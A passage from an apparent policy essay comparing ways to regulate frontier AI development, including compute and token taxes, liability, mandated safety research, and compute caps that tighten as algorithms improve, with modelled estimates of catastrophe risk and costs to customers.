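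Exempting safety research would solve this if inspectors could identify it, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Developers may also disagree about the danger. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites work by Guerreiro and others showing that taxes are inadequate when developers disagree.

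The choice of what to tax also matters. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the tokens a model produces, points out that a tax on computing operations halves if a company finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the computation. This reduces revenue, and it also means that the tax limits risk less as algorithms improve. A fixed cap weakens in the same way. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres push computing to places with lower taxes unless governments coordinate.

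**Liability** puts a price on the harm itself. The government doesn't have to know where the danger begins, because that judgment falls to the developer, which knows its system best. In Jensen's model, each developer already bears a cost if disaster strikes, and liability would raise it. This works for accidents a company can survive and pay for, but not for a catastrophe that would leave it unable to pay damages. Applying liability only to models above a certain size would make the rule simpler, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* calls such thresholds brittle, since companies can restructure to stay below them.

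**Safeguard requirements** are the easiest to check. Weitzman observed that nobody can meter the pollution that seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Where no one can measure the harm, this advantage may determine the choice regardless of the formula's result. American states have started with safeguard requirements. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counts three that had enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks by August. The Institute for Security and Technology lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the recent and pending state laws that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt nationally.

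ARI also reports that the federal government regularly blocks the release of advanced models using criteria it hasn't specified. This is a kind of limit, but developers can't plan for it without knowing the criteria.

Gan's model suggests that a safeguard requirement could substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe without a cap. A lab moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and leaves capability research unchanged. Customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months of rapid progress. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also slowed capability research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

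The figures are based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. The model leaves out the rebound effect, since the lab keeps to its original schedule however safe its systems become. If the lab expanded because its systems were safer, some of the 24 points would disappear.

### Safeguards under a cap that tightens

Each rule covers a weakness of another. In the extension of Trammell's model, a cap on scale turned safety gains into lower risk but left the developer little reason to produce them, which is a reason to require safeguards as well. A combined rule could work like this:

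1. The regulator caps the computing power each developer may use to build new models.
2. Every developer under the cap has to spend a minimum share on safety research, test its models and admit auditors.
3. Each year the regulator measures how much better a model has become for the same computing power, and lowers the cap to match.
4. It raises the cap only when the tests and audits show that larger systems are safe enough.

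The third step depends on measuring algorithmic progress accurately. If the regulator assumes that algorithms get twice as efficient each year and they actually get three times as efficient, effective compute grows by half every year and is 3.4 times the intended level after three years. But the error grows gradually, and later tests can reveal it. Gan cites a supporting result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who find that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best protection in the worst case.

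The AI Futures Project proposes something close to the second and third steps. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. They would have to publish the safety research, including most of the code, so a company that disguised capability work as safety work would fund it alone but share the results with its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5%, in case companies wasted it, and the regulator would adjust the shares as it measured capabilities.

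These are shares, however, so the proposal works like an intensity standard. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 for capability research, and if it bought another million it could use 100,000. Gan also mentions this risk. A cap on the total would prevent this increase.

The AI Futures Project criticises fixed shares for a different reason. Most of the extra time they provide comes while systems are still fairly weak, but a slowdown is worth more later, when systems are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. In the long run, the project prefers a ceiling on each company's risk, for example 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. It would start with simpler rules such as the shares, because a risk ceiling takes longer to prepare. It also warns that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a government could use the assessments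 to punish a company it disliked.

Permit trading fits this design badly. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, and computing power at a careful company is no substitute for the same amount at a careless one. The paper also suggests allowing firms to bank permits for pollutants that accumulate. AI permits should probably expire instead, because one enormous training run using ten years of saved permits could be far more dangerous than ten ordinary runs. Fixed quotas would also avoid the waterbed effect, since rivals couldn't use a cautious developer's unused quota.

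### What an overly strict cap costs

The most obvious drawback is that users lose what AI would have done for them. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, a regulator that has to allow for fairly unproductive safety research makes the lab spend a year on safety research alone, then devote all the computing power that development doesn't need to it. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than its best guess, the smallest loss under a suitable plan would be 4.1%. Each plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe in the worst case it allows for. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing how productive safety research will be, so evidence about which safety methods work would be very valuable to customers as well as regulators.

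A slowdown can also raise the risk. Gan separates the danger of each step to a more capable model from the danger of each month that a model is in use. Slower development takes the same steps over more months. Rules that stretch development from 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing in the extra time. But a year's pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even without useful research, because the early model is fairly safe and the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster with the chips it has accumulated. That result would weaken or reverse if sudden progress were more dangerous than gradual progress, which is a common worry about pauses.

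A cap can also cause leakage, in which activity moves to a more careless developer. If that developer is ten times as dangerous per unit of scale, as in the earlier example, total risk rises once more than a tenth of the lost activity moves to it. A looser cap displaces less activity. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would partly offset leakage by slowing Chinese companies too, because they learn from American models and steal American methods. It still expects a rival to catch up within about a year if the leading American companies stopped.

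It is reasonable to start with a strict cap, since a government can raise it later but can't undo a catastrophe. However, raising the cap won't reverse all the harm done if it was too strict. Patients may have died waiting for a delayed medicine, and a less careful developer that took the lead during the delay won't lose it just because the cap rises.
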